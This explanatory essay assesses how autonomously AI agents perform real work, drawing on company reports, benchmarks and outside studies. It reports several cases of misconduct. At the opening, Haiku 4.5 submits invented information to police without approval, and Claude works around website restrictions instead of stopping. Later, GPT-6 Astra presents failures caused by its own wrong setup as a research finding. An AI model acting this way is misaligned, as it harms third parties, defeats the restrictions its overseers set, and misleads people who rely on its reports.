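Filling in a web form takes very little skill, and Haiku 4.5 did it without anyone's approval, which would count as a high level on most scales of autonomy. The model lacked, or failed to apply, the judgment that nobody should send invented information to the police. A more capable model that asked for approval first would have been less autonomous and would have done better.

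The delay also shows a problem with using uninterrupted work as a sign of success. Nobody stopped the agent because nobody noticed what it was doing, so a log of interventions would have looked the same if the agent had done the job well.

We can't tell from one case how often this happens. Anthropic disclosed it with others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers actions Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

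### Research work at OpenAI

Logs of running time don't measure the quality of the work. AI companies have tried to estimate this for their own staff, and the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the average had reached 5.7 per researcher by October. By then the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, up from just over $600 in August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. These numbers all measure activity, so an agent that runs all night and produces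 nothing useful still adds to them, and OpenAI's researchers presumably don't pay for it themselves.

The estimates of success are more informative. The November report gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without any human help, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Time a person needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

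An agent that needs a single correction counts as a failure here, although it may still have saved the researcher most of a day. The September report also counted successes with help. Over the preceding six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition allows for researchers stepping in.

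In the September report, task lengths were estimated and an AI classifier judged the outcomes. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many tasks with hard-to-check results, where agents tend to do worse.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices can change the success rate even if the agents stay the same. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they learned from experience and four fifths of the tasks they delegated were monitoring, it would rise to 68%. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement in the table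 may have come from better delegation.

People still made most of the decisions about what to research. Very little of what agents wrote in August was high-level planning, and researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment. The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training, so this may already be changing.

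### Three companies, three percentages

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the time a person would need to do it. The ratings come partly from Claude, which is a weakness because a model may misjudge how much it contributed. The supervision can be substantial. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

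Claude's share of the work can rise even if people do as much as before. If staff do 100 hours of work themselves and Claude takes on extra jobs that would have taken them 35 hours, Claude has led 26% of the total. Staff might never have bothered to do some of those jobs by hand, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic could manage with 26% fewer researchers.

Google's figures, published in October with its model Gemini 4 Argon, sound much less dramatic. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Google DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score on the company's internal capability index to more computing power and organizational investment.

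It is tempting to rank the three companies by these percentages, but they measure different things:

| Company | Percentage | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 12% | Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution |
| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work that Claude led, weighted by human time |
| OpenAI | 46% | Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents completed without help |

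The same agent could produce all three figures. If engineers delegate a quarter of their work to an agent and it finishes about half of those tasks alone, a company could report that the agent succeeds half the time, that it leads about a quarter of the engineers' work, or that people are still involved in nearly 90% of that work.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

In November 2026, Naam compared the data from OpenAI and Google with METR's time horizons. METR has not measured every model, so Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

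Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The smaller ratios are a fairer comparison because they use matching models for the benchmark and internal horizons. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the smaller ratios imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

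OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. They are well below 80%, so the calculation has to extend a curve to shorter tasks. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two rates for each month, and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric middle of each group), gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
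| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and using it would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 24. That difference means little, because the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been about 10. OpenAI's numbers therefore support a gap of more than tenfold, but not a specific factor of 33.

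Google's 88% figure is harder to check because it covers code changes of every size, so it can't be converted into a time horizon. It also counts any human contribution, even to a change the agent could have finished alone.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In the table, it barely moved between March and October. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

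### Why the internal horizons are shorter

Some tasks fail for reasons that have little to do with their length. A researcher may describe the job badly, forget to give the agent access to a file, or ask for something impossible. Critics cited impossible tasks as one objection to Naam's comparison, and even a few can have a surprisingly large effect at the 80% success threshold.

Take an agent with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes and a 50% horizon of 128 minutes on clean tasks. Now suppose that 15% of its real tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only if they take a person about five minutes. Its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of what it was, while its 50% horizon falls by only a third, to 85 minutes. This could explain why the gap is so wide at 80%, and why that horizon hardly grew. (The percentage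 is invented, and OpenAI's real share of impossible tasks may be quite different.)

If that is what happened, the horizons are short partly because of the requests rather than the agents. A human contractor would also fail at impossible tasks, though a good one would often notice the problem and ask about it. In OpenAI's November figures, asking would count as needing help.

Messier work probably accounts for much of the rest. To carry out a researcher's request, an agent may need to know what was said in last week's meeting or which of three versions of a program still works, and the result has to fit with everyone else's work.

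METR and companies may also measure human time differently. METR times people new to a project, while a company's estimate may assume a researcher who already knows it. If newcomers need four times as long, that alone would explain a fourfold gap.

Finally, the benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is partly an extrapolation. It estimates a time horizon indirectly, from a general index score, and the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is far longer than most of the tasks METR has timed people on. An error in this estimate could easily double or halve the ratio.

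The gap still matters despite these explanations. The internal data, for all its faults, is the better source for estimating how long an agent can work unaided at a company. The comparison is weaker as an argument against METR's trend, because METR doesn't claim that the trend holds for such work.

### Freelance projects

Outside tests on real work can avoid the problem of delegation by giving every agent the same projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such test, the Remote Labor Index, which has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A paid professional has already done each project well. People compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

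| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The last three scores come from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first and last scores correspond to 6 and 99 successes on 240 projects, so chance can't explain the increase. But better models account for only part of it. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 better supporting software than earlier agents had, and Fable 5.2 got its score at a high effort setting, which uses more computing per project.

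This is some of the best evidence that AI agents have become more useful for paid work, because it measures whether a client would accept the result. Mowshowitz thinks the gain is large enough to show that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that no AI could do before. Yet Opus 5.5, with half the score, was still slightly ahead on two other tests in which a judge compares finished work, and Mowshowitz still uses it for most purposes. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most of an employee's work, because the client has to explain them to a stranger anyway.

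### Work at Epoch AI

In a test closer to employment, Epoch AI gave models the kind of work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. Staff marked each result against a list of requirements they would expect a colleague to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

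Epoch AI would still have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Anyone who relied on the report without checking the setup would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if the agent had done everything else well.

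The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 put far too much in a graphic even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a staff designer made a simple one.

Newer models did not change the main result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two are roughly equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So two models can score about the same on even a good average of many benchmarks and still differ greatly in how well they do a particular organization's work.

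Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered, which helps explain why no model has completely succeeded at any task in the test. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing mastered tasks, models could take over more and more of its work while still failing every task left in the test.

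Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41% of freelance projects but did not meet the standard for employees on any of Epoch AI's tasks. Both results are believable because a client who ordered a single animation can accept it as it is, while an employer needs work that fits its style and methods and that colleagues can rely on without redoing it.

### Outside checks on company figures

The companies decide which of their internal records to publish. Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls this lack of disclosure irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. If Anthropic's agents were much better than its rivals', Naam's ratios would not show it.

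Outside researchers can learn somewhat more from a company's confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on such information. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on benchmarks with clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

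The results of a controlled experiment don't depend on which tasks users choose or which records are studied. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same training program run faster. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the models were assigned at random, users' trust or choice of tasks can't explain the difference.

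The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear score, and it had no comparison group working without AI. It measured people and agents working together, so an agent could have been very helpful without being autonomous at all.
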